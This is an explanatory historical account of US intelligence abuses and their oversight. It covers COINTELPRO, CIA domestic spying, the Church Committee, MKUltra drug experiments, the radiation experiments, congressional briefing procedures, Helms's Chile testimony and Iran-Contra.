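The NSA also kept a watch list of people whose international messages its analysts were to pick out, and in 1969 it named this work MINARET. Other agencies supplied most of the American names. General Lew Allen, the NSA's director, told the committee in October 1975 that the lists had included about 1,650 Americans between 1967 and 1973, about 450 of them in connection with drugs. An internal NSA history declassified in 2013 identified several people on the list, including King, the boxer Muhammad Ali, and two senators who later served on the committee, Frank Church and Howard Baker.

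In 1967, under pressure from President Lyndon Johnson, the CIA began CHAOS, a search for foreign influence on American protesters, although the law that created the agency bars it from internal security work. By 1973 the program's staff had indexed some 300,000 people by computer and kept separate files on about 7,200 Americans and more than 100 domestic groups. The CIA repeatedly reported that it had found no significant foreign control of the antiwar movement, but the files continued to grow as the White House kept asking.

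### What presidents and attorneys general knew

Hoover told some people outside the FBI about COINTELPRO, but selectively. In 1958 he wrote to Attorney General William Rogers and an assistant to President Dwight Eisenhower that the FBI was working to disrupt the Communist Party. He described how informants stirred up arguments and agents mailed propaganda anonymously. His notes for a Cabinet briefing that year contained similar information, as did papers for his closed testimony to a House appropriations subcommittee in several years, though no transcript survives to show what he told the subcommittee. The FBI could not show that anyone outside it had learned of the programs against the Socialist Workers Party, Black nationalists or the New Left, and none of the letters mentioned the more dangerous methods.

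The committee found no sign that any of these officials objected or asked for more detail, and the FBI took their silence as permission. In 1965 Hoover wrote to Attorney General Nicholas Katzenbach about "penetration and disruption" of the Klan, and Katzenbach wrote back to congratulate him. Katzenbach later testified that he remembered neither letter and that Hoover would hardly have sought approval from attorneys general who would have refused it. In 1967 his successor, Ramsey Clark, received a ten-page memo that mentioned "provoking scandal" in the Florida Klan. Clark thought he had probably never read it. One of the two men testified that he had been too busy to know what the FBI was doing, and the other that it would have been politically impossible to stop Hoover even if he had known.

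Presidents also had reasons not to look closely at the FBI, since it supplied them with political information. Roosevelt asked it to file the names of citizens who sent telegrams opposing his defense policy. Under John Kennedy, the FBI tapped the phones of a congressional staff member, a lobbyist and a law firm. Johnson had it run checks on the campaign staff of Barry Goldwater, his opponent in 1964, and compare senators' statements on Vietnam with the Communist Party's position. Nixon authorised wiretaps that brought him information about a Supreme Court justice. The Church Committee found that the FBI also volunteered political information, sometimes apparently "to curry favor".

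Several of the people in charge of the FBI also used the information it collected. A president who had asked the FBI for gossip about a senator was badly placed to investigate how it collected information about Martin Luther King Jr. The usual account of delegation doesn't fit this case well, because it assumes that the people in charge want to know what their agents are doing.

### How the committee got the files

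The Senate voted 82 to 4 to set up the committee on 27 January 1975, a month after a newspaper reported that the CIA had spied on Americans. Church chaired it, and its eleven members were six Democrats and five Republicans. The Senate gave it fourteen specific questions, the power to subpoena witnesses and documents, and a staff that grew to about 150.

The full committee met 126 times and examined some 800 witnesses, about 250 of them under oath in closed sessions, 50 in public and the rest in interviews. Agencies, the White House and presidential libraries handed over about 110,000 pages of documents, mostly through negotiation. The committee reported generally good cooperation, but also long delays, particularly at the start. Under one rule, an agency could not release a document until every agency mentioned in it had reviewed it.

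The committee also accepted limits, including a promise to the FBI not to identify informants. The COINTELPRO unit chief would not tell the committee's staff about one action because it involved foreign counterintelligence. The FBI had called that action the "most effective single blow" it ever struck against American communism. The staff also could not establish whether COINTELPRO had ended in 1971. The FBI first told them it had found no similar actions after that date, then produced two, and the staff discovered a third. Further examples could have been in any of more than 500,000 case files, but no one was going to search every file.

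Investigators' conclusions about COINTELPRO depended heavily on which documents they read. In an earlier Justice Department review, in 1974, a committee under Assistant Attorney General Henry Petersen worked from FBI summaries that left out who the targets were. The committee called some practices "abhorrent in a free society", but judged the interference with free speech "insubstantial" and recommended against a criminal investigation. It reached this view partly by dividing the actions into small categories. If poison-pen letters to spouses made up only 1 percent of the actions, for example, it treated them as minor. The Church Committee's staff, who read the original memos, reached a very different conclusion.

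The Church Committee concluded from this experience that senior officials' briefings do not adequately describe what agencies do, and that overseers therefore need regular access to working documents.

### Findings and dissents

The Church Committee blamed both the agencies and their superiors. Agencies had concealed illegal programs or disclosed only the milder parts. But the committee concluded that systematic excesses would not have occurred if supervisors had done their jobs and someone had set clear lines of authority. Church wrote that the problem was not "the product of any single administration, party, or man." The evidence supports him, since the abuses ran from Roosevelt's administration to Nixon's.

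The committee also found that officials seldom discussed the law. William Sullivan, who ran FBI domestic intelligence for ten years, testified that he had never heard anyone ask whether a course of action was lawful or ethical. Programs with limited aims also kept growing. Tom Charles Huston, a White House aide who coordinated a 1970 plan for more domestic spying, described how investigators might move from targeting the "kid with a bomb" to the "kid with a picket sign", and then to one with the wrong bumper sticker.

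The committee established that several agencies had broken the law for decades and that nobody in authority had stopped them. Its findings do not show how common abuse was across all intelligence work, because it chose to examine programs that looked suspect.

The domestic volume made 96 recommendations, most of which would have limited investigators to examining people's conduct rather than their opinions. Goldwater, a committee member, and the vice-chairman, John Tower, did not sign the final report. Tower objected mainly to the remedy, which he thought would restrain the president and give Congress a share in running intelligence. The FBI had checked up on Goldwater's own campaign staff on Johnson's behalf, but Goldwater feared that publishing so much about secret operations would embarrass the country and damage its foreign policy.

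Tower was right that a rule Congress writes to prevent a past abuse may later block something useful. But the majority's proposals would still have allowed domestic investigations of foreign spies and, under controls, of people likely to commit terrorist violence. Goldwater's worry about publication applied much better to operations abroad than to letters the FBI had sent to American husbands and wives.

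### What became law and what did not

Undoing some of the reforms that followed would take an act of Congress, but a president or attorney general could revoke others.

| Reform | Form | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Senate and House intelligence committees, 1976 and 1977 | Resolution of each chamber | That chamber alone |
| Limits on giving tax returns to other agencies, 1976 | Statute | Congress |
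| Single ten-year term for FBI directors, 1976 | Statute | Congress |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, 1978 | Statute | Congress |
| Duty to keep the intelligence committees informed, 1980 | Statute | Congress |
| Presidential orders on intelligence, 1976, 1978 and 1981 | Executive order | Any president |
| Guidelines for FBI domestic investigations, 1976 | Attorney general's order | Any attorney general |

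The 1978 act addressed warrantless taps like those of the Hoover years by requiring orders from the surveillance court. It also barred officials from treating an American as a foreign agent solely because of activity that the First Amendment protects. But it did not cover informants, anonymous letters or calls to employers, which had caused much of the harm in COINTELPRO.

From 1976, Attorney General Edward Levi's guidelines required the FBI to have specific facts pointing to violence and a federal crime before it could open a full investigation of a domestic group. Levi also wanted Congress to set out the FBI's powers in a statutory charter. Congress considered one in 1979 but never passed it.

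The guidelines were the reform aimed most directly at COINTELPRO, but they were also among the easiest to reverse, because attorneys general could loosen them without a vote in Congress. William French Smith did so in 1983. In 2002 John Ashcroft let agents attend public meetings and search the internet for signs of terrorism without suspecting anyone in particular. In 2008 Michael Mukasey created "assessments", which agents could open for an approved purpose without any factual basis for suspecting the person concerned. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts the records agencies may keep on how people exercise First Amendment rights, but it makes an exception for authorised law enforcement.

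The people responsible mostly escaped punishment. The Justice Department prosecuted nobody for COINTELPRO itself. In 1980 a jury did convict two senior FBI officials, Mark Felt and Edward Miller, for authorising illegal break-ins during a hunt for fugitive radicals, but President Ronald Reagan pardoned them the next year.

### Did the reforms weaken intelligence before 2001?

On the day of the 11 September 2001 attacks, former secretary of state James Baker blamed the Church Committee for weakening American intelligence. Other critics made the same charge in the following weeks, arguing that the reforms had created legal barriers for investigators and led officers to avoid risks.

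The best evidence for the charge is "the wall", which restricted information sharing between intelligence agents and criminal investigators. It grew out of the 1978 act, which allowed surveillance to gather foreign intelligence. Government lawyers worried that judges would see the wiretaps as a way around the stricter rules for criminal cases, and in 1995 the Justice Department issued formal limits on sharing. In late August 2001, an FBI agent in New York asked to join the search for Khalid al-Mihdhar, who would help hijack a plane two weeks later. Headquarters refused because the agent worked on criminal cases.

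The 9/11 Commission concluded that headquarters had misunderstood the rules and the agent could have joined the search. In 2002, the court that hears appeals from the surveillance court held that the 1978 act had never required the wall. The reform contributed to the failure mainly because officials read into it a restriction that Congress had not written.

Other failures had nothing to do with the committee. The CIA knew in January 2000 that al-Mihdhar had a US visa, and by March that his companion Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. It did not ask for either man to be put on the government's watch list until August 2001, though no reform from the 1970s prevented it from asking sooner. Levi's guidelines did not cover the FBI's investigations of al-Qaeda, because international terrorism fell under separate and more permissive rules.

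It is harder to test whether the reforms made officers timid, because there are no records of operations that nobody proposed. The FBI's domestic security investigations did fall from thousands in the mid-1970s to a few hundred by 1977. But the old system had also harmed security. In fiscal 1976 the FBI budgeted more than twice as much for domestic security informants as for informants against organised crime. Some witnesses told the committee that work against foreign spies had suffered while agents checked up on protesters.

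Congress also removed the wall between intelligence and criminal investigators fairly easily once it wanted to. In October 2001, just over six weeks after the September 11 attacks, the Patriot Act changed the purpose requirement and expressly allowed the two groups to work together.

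## MKUltra and secret experiments on people

MKUltra was a CIA program of research into controlling human behaviour with drugs, hypnosis and other methods. It ran from 1953 to 1964, and its staff arranged for people to take LSD, a powerful hallucinogen, without knowing it. MKUltra's managers wrote down as little as they could, and the CIA's director had excused them from many of the agency's own checks. The FBI, by contrast, had kept detailed files on COINTELPRO and made agents ask permission. Much of the public evidence on MKUltra comes from *Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification* (1977), a Senate Select Committee on Intelligence hearing record that reprints the Church Committee's chapter on the experiments.

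### A program without contracts

In the early 1950s CIA officers believed that communist interrogators were using drugs on prisoners, and they had reports that the Soviet Union had tried to buy the world's supply of LSD. One officer later testified that they were "literally terrified". At first they looked for defences against these drugs, but they soon wanted drugs of their own that would make people talk or obey against their will.

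On 3 April 1953 Richard Helms, a senior official in the CIA's clandestine service, asked Director Allen Dulles to let the technical staff spend about 6 percent of its research budget without formal contracts. His proposal is attached to the CIA inspector general's 1963 *Report of Inspection of MKULTRA*. Helms argued that contracts would reveal the government's interest, and that capable scientists were very reluctant to sign anything connecting them with the work because it could ruin their reputations. Dulles approved the plan ten days later. He accepted the scientists' reluctance as a reason to forgo contracts, though it might have led him to ask whether the work was ethical.

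The technical staff could now draw money simply by certifying that an expense was proper. The CIA allowed limited audits within the first year, but the staff had not reserved the right to inspect contractors' books, and the auditors could not verify how at least one contractor had used its grants. MKUltra's share of the research budget eventually reached 20 percent.

Much of the money went through front foundations. One, the Society for the Investigation of Human Ecology, gave out about $150,000 a year, according to John Gittinger, a CIA psychologist who worked with it but was unsure of the figure. Many of the researchers it paid never knew the money came from the CIA. The agency also gave $375,000 to a private medical institution's building fund through an intermediary. The gift looked private, so the government matched it with federal funds. The CIA's general counsel had written an opinion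 that the arrangement was legal.

Surviving records list 149 subprojects, 185 outside researchers and 80 institutions, including universities, hospitals, drug companies and three prisons. Some of the work was fairly ordinary, such as sleep research and library searches. Fourteen subprojects definitely tested drugs or alcohol on volunteers, and another nineteen probably did. The volunteers' consent was sometimes questionable. At a federal prison for addicts in Lexington, Kentucky, researchers gave inmates the drug they were addicted to as a reward for taking hallucinogens.

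### Drugging strangers

Six subprojects tested drugs on people without their knowledge. For the best-known tests, the CIA used federal narcotics agents, chiefly George White, who ran apartments in New York and San Francisco under the name Morgan Hall. An agent might meet someone in a bar, invite them to the apartment and put LSD in their food or drink while a CIA officer watched through a one-way mirror. Nobody checked the subjects' health beforehand, and no doctor was present. Several became ill for hours or days, and at least one went to the hospital.

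Helms defended the tests by arguing that only unsuspecting subjects would show how a drug worked in practice, since the CIA's real targets would not know they had taken it. This made some sense as experimental design, but the tests could reveal little about the drug's effects because the narcotics agents were not trained observers and seldom saw a subject after the first few hours.

The Army ran similar experiments, giving LSD to more than 1,000 soldiers. Their consent forms did not name the drug or describe its risks. The soldiers also had to sign a secrecy statement under which they could face military punishment for talking about the tests, which might have stopped a sick soldier from telling a doctor what had happened.

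### Frank Olson

Frank Olson was a civilian scientist at the Army's biological warfare centre in Maryland. On 19 November 1953, at a retreat for Army and CIA researchers, CIA officer Robert Lashbrook put LSD in a bottle of Cointreau, and Olson drank some. Sidney Gottlieb, the chemist who ran MKUltra, told the group about the LSD roughly twenty minutes after they finished their drinks. The head of the clandestine service had forbidden anyone to use LSD without his personal approval, but Gottlieb had asked only his immediate supervisor.

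Olson became depressed and paranoid over the next few days. The CIA took him to New York to see Harold Abramson, an allergist with no degree in psychiatry, whose LSD research the agency had indirectly funded. Early on 28 November Olson fell to his death from a tenth-floor hotel room he was sharing with Lashbrook. The CIA helped his family obtain death benefits but did not tell them about the LSD. They learned of it in 1975, when a presidential commission published an account of the case.

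Some of Olson's relatives believe he was murdered. A forensic team that examined his body in 1994 found a head injury that its leader thought predated the fall, and Manhattan prosecutors reopened the case but charged nobody. In 2013 a federal judge dismissed a suit by Olson's sons, mainly because they had filed it too late, but said that public records supported many of their allegations. The evidence for the drugging and the concealment is very strong, but the evidence for murder is much weaker because Lashbrook, the only known witness, said that the crash of glass had woken him.

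Dulles wrote to Gottlieb and the supervisor to criticise their judgment, but his deputy sent word that the letters were "not reprimands" and would not go into their files. On the day Dulles signed the letters, the CIA's inspector general reviewed a paper in which the same technical staff described plans to question unwitting people under drugs, and the tests went ahead.

The secrecy around Olson's death also endangered other people. Army intelligence officers planned to use LSD in real interrogations partly because they believed it had never caused lasting harm. The CIA had not told them about Olson, even though he had worked for the Army.

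### Ewen Cameron in Montreal

Ewen Cameron directed the Allan Memorial Institute, a psychiatric hospital at McGill University. His "depatterning" treatment combined drugged sleep with repeated electric shocks to break down a patient's habits of thought. He then played patients recorded messages over and over for weeks, a method called "psychic driving." Many patients had come to him with common complaints such as anxiety or depression after childbirth, and some lost much of their memory.

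The CIA began paying for part of this work through the Human Ecology society in 1957. Cameron had developed his methods before then, and the Canadian government funded him too, though popular accounts often describe the treatment as a CIA experiment. Gittinger testified that, to his knowledge, the society's foreign grantees did not know the money came from the CIA, and he called its spending abroad "utter stupidity". The CIA paid for dangerous work on patients who had not agreed to be research subjects, but it is much less clear that the agency designed or directed that work.

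### What the inspector general found

In spring 1963 John Vance, a member of the inspector general's staff, accidentally discovered the tests on unwitting people during a survey of the technical division. A 1957 survey had missed them, although the inspector general's office had seen the 1954 paper. The general counsel, who had blamed Olson's death on "culpable negligence", did not learn of the later tests until the 1970s.

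The inspector general reported that only two people in the division fully understood MKUltra, and that most of what they knew was unrecorded. The staff kept no records of how they planned and approved tests. Ten years of work had produced little. Gottlieb himself had reported in 1960 that nobody had found an effective truth serum or knockout pill, and that the CIA had used disabling drugs in only nine operations. By 1963 the only substantial improvement was in drugs that supported ordinary interrogation.

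The inspector general recommended an end to covert tests on Americans. He discussed their rights and the risk of illness, but his main reason was the risk that exposure would damage the CIA. He suggested that agents overseas were better placed to run realistic tests. His predecessor, who was even more protective of the agency, had called some of the division's work "unethical and sometimes illegal" in 1957 and concluded that the CIA should hide it from the public. Both men worked inside the CIA and reported to its director, so nobody independent of the agency represented the public's interest.

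Helms at first replied that he had briefed the director, John McCone, who had not disagreed, so the tests would continue. An aide to McCone later testified that approval by silence was particularly common for the most sensitive projects. The CIA suspended the tests after the inspector general reported, and in 1964 it tightened the program's administration. That November, Helms asked for a decision to resume the tests or cancel them for good, and admitted that "we have no answer to the moral issue". He never got a formal answer. The CIA disciplined nobody, and Helms became its director in 1966.

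### The burned files and the seven boxes

In January 1973, when Gottlieb and Helms were both preparing to retire, Gottlieb suggested destroying the MKUltra files and Helms agreed. Helms testified that they wanted to spare outsiders who had helped the CIA from questions and embarrassment. One of Gottlieb's assistants had objected that the agency would lose research worth millions of dollars. The CIA's own rules required it to keep enough records for a stranger to reconstruct the whole story years later.

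Seven boxes of MKUltra files survived because of a filing mistake. A budget office had sent them to a records centre in 1970, so the staff who destroyed the other files missed them, as did the officials who searched for records on behalf of the Church Committee in 1975. A CIA employee found them in 1977 while answering Freedom of Information requests. According to the National Security Archive (2024), a private research group that collects declassified documents, the first request had come from John Marks, a former State Department official. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the agency found the papers in March but did not tell Congress until July.

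At the Senate hearing that August, the CIA's new director, Stansfield Turner, gave the senators the names of researchers and institutions in confidence and promised to look for victims. Philip Goldman, a former employee who had monitored spending on the apartments, said he could not remember what the money was for. When Kennedy asked if he had had the impression that Gottlieb knew what was going on, Goldman said he hadn't asked.

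The boxes held mostly vouchers and accounts, and none of the papers named anyone the CIA had drugged without their knowledge. Nobody can now establish how many of these people there were, how many suffered lasting harm, or everything the CIA did with the drugs abroad. Some of this information would be missing even if Gottlieb had kept his files, because his staff never wrote it down.

### The radiation experiments

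A later inquiry into radiation experiments had much better records. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the atomic bomb program and its successor injected eighteen hospital patients with plutonium, almost certainly without telling most of them what it was. They wanted to know how quickly the body gets rid of plutonium so they could set safety limits for workers. After a newspaper identified several of the patients in 1993, President Bill Clinton appointed an advisory committee and ordered agencies to search their files. In 1995 the committee reported on nearly 4,000 federally sponsored experiments from 1944 to 1974. Most used small tracer doses that probably did no physical harm.

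The committee also learned why officials had kept some experiments secret. In April 1947 Colonel O. G. Haywood of the Atomic Energy Commission, which had taken over the bomb program, ordered staff to withhold documents on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits" and to classify them Secret. Officials rarely put such motives in writing, but this memo survived. The committee learned less about the CIA. MKUltra's managers had considered radiation a suitable subject for research, and without their files the committee could not rule out that they had tested it on people.

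### What the victims recovered

Few victims could sue until the government admitted what it had done, and by then many were old or dead.

| Who received money | Year | Amount | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank Olson's family | 1976 | $750,000 | Act of Congress |
| Estate of Harold Blauer, killed by an Army-funded mescaline test in 1953 | 1987 | About $700,000 | Federal court judgment |
| Nine of Cameron's patients | 1988 | $750,000 in total | Settlement with the US government |
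| 77 of Cameron's patients | From 1992 | C$100,000 each | Canadian government payments |
| James Stanley | 1996 | About $400,000 | Arbitration under an act of Congress |
| Families of 12 people injected with plutonium or uranium | 1996 | $4.8 million in total | Settlement with the US government |

James Stanley, an Army sergeant, volunteered in 1958 to test protective clothing and was secretly given LSD. He had hallucinations and memory loss, and his marriage ended. He found out about the LSD in 1975, when the Army invited him to join a follow-up study. In *United States v. Stanley* (1987), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that he could not sue the officials responsible because his injuries arose from military service. The majority feared that such lawsuits would draw judges into military discipline. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor argued in dissent that experimenting on unwitting soldiers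 was so far outside the military's proper work that this reasoning should not protect it.

*CIA v. Sims* (1985) made it harder to find out who had done MKUltra research. A lawyer and a doctor had asked for the names of the program's researchers and institutions. The Supreme Court held that the CIA could withhold the researchers' names because they were "intelligence sources", even if they would have taken part without a promise of secrecy. It also accepted a version of the mosaic argument for withholding institutions' names, which might help someone identify a researcher. By then the CIA had released the names of 59 institutions that had agreed to disclosure.

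Canada rejected most of the patients who applied for its payments. Quebec courts later held that the United States was immune from a proposed class action by patients and their families, but in 2025 a judge allowed the case to proceed against the Canadian government, McGill and the hospital. Historians gained better access to the evidence in December 2024, when the National Security Archive helped publish more than 1,200 records, including Gottlieb's 1983 testimony in the Canadian patients' lawsuit. Most came from papers that Marks had obtained decades earlier, and they do not replace the files that Gottlieb destroyed.

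### The rules that now apply

The Defense Department already had a strict rule on human experiments when MKUltra began, but it did not bind the CIA. In February 1953 Defense Secretary Charles Wilson required voluntary consent in research on atomic, biological and chemical warfare, following the code that judges set out at the Nuremberg trial of Nazi doctors. He classified the order Top Secret, so many of the people who should have followed it probably never saw it.

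In 1976 President Gerald Ford banned intelligence agencies from testing drugs on people without their written, witnessed consent. *Human Drug Testing by the CIA, 1977* (1977) records the hearings in which Kennedy's Senate Subcommittee on Health and Scientific Research considered a bill for a presidential commission to protect research subjects. Since 1981 Executive Order 12333 has required intelligence agencies to follow the Department of Health and Human Services' rules for all research on human subjects. Those rules, known as the Common Rule, generally require informed consent and approval by a review board with at least one member from outside the institution.

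A review board can waive consent for minimal-risk research if the research would be impracticable without the waiver. The head of an agency can also exempt particular research from some or all of the Common Rule, provided the substitute procedures respect the rule's basic ethical principles. The agency must normally publish a notice of the exemption, but a statute or executive order can remove that duty. In 1997 Clinton told agencies to amend the rule so that nobody could waive consent in classified research. The Defense Department's own instructions include such a ban, but the Common Rule still does not.

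The 2017 revision of the Common Rule excluded "authorized operational activities" in support of intelligence and defense from its definition of research, and let each agency decide which activities qualify. MKUltra shows how easily research and operations can overlap. In 1963 the CIA inspector general noted that using the drugs in real operations was a way of testing them, because nobody could predict how a person would react.

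## How Congress is briefed and how officials have misled it

Congress learns about secret programs mainly from briefings that intelligence officials give to a few legislators in a guarded room. When the CIA was drugging strangers in the 1950s, no law required it to brief Congress. Since 1980, intelligence agencies have had to keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of what they do and plan to do, including their failures and any illegal activity. But legislators have few ways to check what they hear, and senior officials have several times given them false information.

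### Who hears what

The number of legislators who hear about a program depends on the kind of activity and on how sensitive officials judge it to be.

| Activity | Who normally hears of it | Who hears in the most sensitive cases |
|---|---|---|
| Covert action | Both intelligence committees, through a written presidential finding | The Gang of Eight |
| Other intelligence work, such as collection | Both intelligence committees | The "Gang of Four", the two senior members of each committee |
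| Defense Department special access programs | The armed services and appropriations committees | The chair and senior minority member of each of those committees |

Congress created the Gang of Eight procedure in 1980, months after President Carter attempted the Iran hostage rescue without telling lawmakers about it. Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, suggested presidents could tell a smaller group "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications*. The law's sponsors expected the eight to decide when to tell the full committees. By 2013 neither committee seemed to have written rules for doing so, and participants said the executive branch had insisted on the procedures that did exist.

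In 2009 the House committee tried to take control of who could attend these briefings. President Obama's advisers threatened a veto, and Congress settled for requiring written reasons and the 180-day review.

No statute mentions Gang of Four briefings. The Congressional Research Service notes that committee leaders have reportedly accepted them for collection programs that officials consider too sensitive for the full committees. The Bush administration restricted briefings on its warrantless surveillance and on the CIA's detention program for years. In 2009 Dennis Blair, the nominee for Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate committee that neither program had been a covert action. The Federation of American Scientists (2009) pointed out that Gang of Eight limits therefore should not have applied to either.

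The Defense Department must notify the defense committees of a new special access program at least 30 days before starting it. If the secretary of defense decides that including certain details in a report would harm national security, the U.S. Code allows the secretary to give them only to the chair and senior minority member of each committee.

Most of the intelligence budget is in a classified annex, which members of Congress must go to a secure room to read. The CIA usually starts a covert action with money from its contingency reserve, which Congress refills each year. If the Gang of Eight disliked an operation, they could urge their colleagues not to refill the reserve, but they would have to tell those colleagues about the operation first.

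Members of Congress do not need security clearances, but their staff do. The rules for handling secrets differ between the two chambers and among offices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026). Critics of Gang of Eight briefings complain that members cannot take notes, consult a lawyer or talk to others on their committee. Supporters reply that the eight members can take their concerns directly to the president and are powerful enough to block funding.

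### Senator Rockefeller's letter

On 17 July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a briefing on a secret NSA program that intercepted some Americans' international calls and emails without court orders. That day he wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff, so he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" the program (quoted in Media Matters, 2006). The Norman Lear Center's *Read Rockefeller's Letter* says that he wrote the letter by hand because he could not tell even a typist about the program, and that he kept a sealed copy.

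Rockefeller released the letter in December 2005, after *The New York Times* had exposed the program. Pat Roberts, the committee's Republican chairman, said he was "puzzled" by the letter and disputed that Rockefeller had been unable to act, according to The Washington Times (2005). Cheney later dismissed it as "a bit of a CYA letter", meaning Rockefeller had written it to protect himself. He said that nobody at the briefings had objected, and that Rockefeller later had to ask Cheney's office for a copy of the letter, according to The Hill's *Cheney Calls Rockefeller Wiretap Objection A ‘CYA’*.

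The letter is good evidence that Rockefeller had doubts in 2003, since Cheney's office had received it, but it doesn't show what he said aloud. Roberts was right that a senator has other options, such as demanding that the whole committee be briefed on the program or opposing its budget, but Rockefeller would have needed votes from colleagues who were not allowed to know about the program.

Rockefeller could also have described the program on the Senate floor. The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects legislators from prosecution for what they say in Congress. Senator Mike Gravel relied on it in 1971 when he read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee meeting. But the Senate can still punish a member who reveals secrets, and the agencies would probably have told Rockefeller as little as possible afterward.

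### A disclosure rule the Senate has not used

The resolution that created the Senate Intelligence Committee lets the Senate publish classified information even if the president objects. *A Closer Look at the Senate's Procedures for Releasing Classified Information* (2014), a post on Point of Order, a legal blog about Congress, describes the steps. The committee first votes that disclosure would serve the public interest. It then consults the Senate's two party leaders and notifies the president, who has five days to object. The president must object personally and in writing, and certify that the threat to the national interest outweighs any public interest in disclosure.

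After an objection, the committee or the two leaders together may send the question to the full Senate, but they do not have to. The Senate would debate it in closed session and then vote in public, without revealing what the vote was about.

The Anchorage Daily News (2013) reported that the committee had never used the procedure in nearly forty years, even though some members said secrecy rules had stopped them from warning the public about the NSA's telephone program. A year later, the full Senate had apparently still never voted under it. The drafters had expected such votes to be rare because they thought the committee and the president would usually reach an agreement.

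The House has a similar rule, which the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025) also describes. The House Intelligence Committee used it in 2018 to release a memo by its Republican chairman, Devin Nunes, criticising the FBI's surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser. President Trump approved the release, so the committee did not need the House to overrule him.

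### Why legislators put in so little effort

McCubbins and Schwartz thought legislators were sensible to prefer "fire alarms", in which they respond to complaints, to "police patrols", in which a committee regularly inspects a sample of an agency's work. Responding to complaints takes less time and earns credit from the voters who complained. Secret programs prompt few complaints, so the intelligence committees have to rely on patrols.

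Loch Johnson, a political scientist who worked for Frank Church on the Church Committee, argued that congressional attention to intelligence comes in bursts. In his "shock theory", Congress investigates hard and passes some reforms after a scandal or disaster reaches the front pages, then drifts back to light supervision until the next shock. His examples include the domestic spying stories of 1974, Iran-Contra and the September 11 attacks. The theory describes the timing well, but it doesn't explain why members do so little between shocks.

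The political scientist Amy Zegart found in *Eyes on Spies* that Congress did far less oversight of intelligence than of other policy areas, and she blamed the incentives that legislators face. In an interview with Henry Farrell, she explained that the intelligence committees bring no jobs or benefits to a member's district. The subject takes a lot of time to learn, and members can't tell voters much about their work. Michael Hayden, who had run both the NSA and the CIA, told her that no one ever got a bridge built by serving on the intelligence committees.

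The committees' own rules made this worse. The Senate limited members to eight years on its committee until 2004, and the House still had a limit when Zegart's book appeared in 2011, so members often had to leave once they understood the subject. The intelligence committees also share control of spending with the appropriations committees, which provide the money. No intelligence authorisation act became law for fiscal years 2006 to 2009 (President George W. Bush vetoed the one Congress passed for 2008), but the agencies could still spend. The 9/11 Commission called the system "dysfunctional" in 2004 and suggested letting one committee both authorise spending and provide the money, which neither chamber has fully done. Zegart concluded that oversight suited legislators who wanted to be re-elected and to protect their committees' jurisdiction, but was "poorly designed to serve the national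 interest".

Counting hearings probably understates what the committees do, because their staff also read documents, visit agencies and ask questions by phone. Outsiders can't measure that work or tell how often it changes anything.

### What quiet oversight can change

Some private questioning seems to have mattered. In 2011 Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall pressed officials for evidence that the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' email records was useful, and the NSA ended the program that year. The senators later said that officials could not provide any evidence. The government said it ended the program for operational and resource reasons, so the senators' questions may not have been the only cause.

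In 2004 *Time* magazine reported that Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic leader in the House, had objected to a plan for the CIA to help favoured candidates in Iraq's coming election, and that the White House had dropped it. The journalist Seymour Hersh reported a year later that the administration had gone ahead anyway, through channels it kept from Congress. A White House spokesman denied this.

*Tip Toeing through the Tulips with Congress* examines the domestic politics of covert American attempts to change foreign governments. It argues that congressional attention to covert action has constrained presidents' use of these operations. On this view, legislators can influence a president without a formal veto because the White House expects hard questions and wants to avoid them.

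That influence depends on continued briefings. In August 2020 John Ratcliffe, then Director of National Intelligence, cut back briefings to Congress on election security. According to Good Authority, Senator Marco Rubio, a Republican, said that congressional oversight of intelligence faced a "historic crisis".

A similar dispute followed the American bombing of Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. According to press reports at the time, the administration told Republican leaders beforehand but the senior Democrats on both intelligence committees only afterwards. The White House said it had made courtesy calls to both parties. Days later, after reporters obtained an early assessment of the damage, officials said they would share less classified information with Congress. The bombing was an acknowledged military operation, so the covert action rules did not require a presidential finding, and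 Democrats had mainly custom to cite in their objections.

### Richard Helms and Chile

On 7 February 1973 Richard Helms testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which was considering his nomination as ambassador to Iran. He had just left the CIA, where he had recently agreed to have the MKUltra files destroyed. Senator Stuart Symington asked whether, while at the CIA, he had tried "to overthrow the government of Chile". Helms said, "No, sir." Symington asked whether the agency had passed money to opponents of Chile's socialist president, Salvador Allende, and Helms again said, "No, sir."

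In fact, President Nixon had ordered Helms in September 1970 to keep Allende from taking office. The CIA had encouraged Chilean officers to stage a coup, and after that failed it paid opposition parties and a newspaper. The Church Committee's staff reported that the United States spent about $8 million on covert action in Chile between the 1970 election and the September 1973 coup.

In 1977 Helms pleaded no contest to two misdemeanour charges of failing to testify fully. The Justice Department accepted the plea partly because a trial might have revealed secrets. The judge told Helms that he stood before the court "in disgrace and shame", fined him $2,000 and gave him a two-year suspended sentence. Former colleagues paid the fine with money they collected at a lunch.

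Helms argued that he had sworn to protect the CIA's secrets and that the committee was not entitled to them. That might have justified refusing to answer, but it was a much weaker reason to give senators a false answer, which they had no reason to investigate.

### Iran-Contra

Iran-Contra combined two secret operations under President Ronald Reagan. His aides sold weapons to Iran, hoping to help free Americans held hostage in Lebanon. They used some of the profits to support the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, although Congress had banned military aid to the rebels in 1984.

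Reagan signed a finding for the arms sales to Iran on 17 January 1986 and told the CIA not to inform Congress. The intelligence committees learned of the sales that November, after a Lebanese magazine exposed them. Reagan had also signed an earlier finding retroactively approving a shipment the CIA had assisted. His national security adviser, John Poindexter, testified that he had torn up the earlier finding because it would embarrass the president.

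In 1986 the law required "timely" notice when a president had not told Congress in advance. That December the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel argued that the law left the president "virtually unfettered discretion" over when to give notice. In 1991 Congress banned findings that approve past actions, but it did not define "timely".

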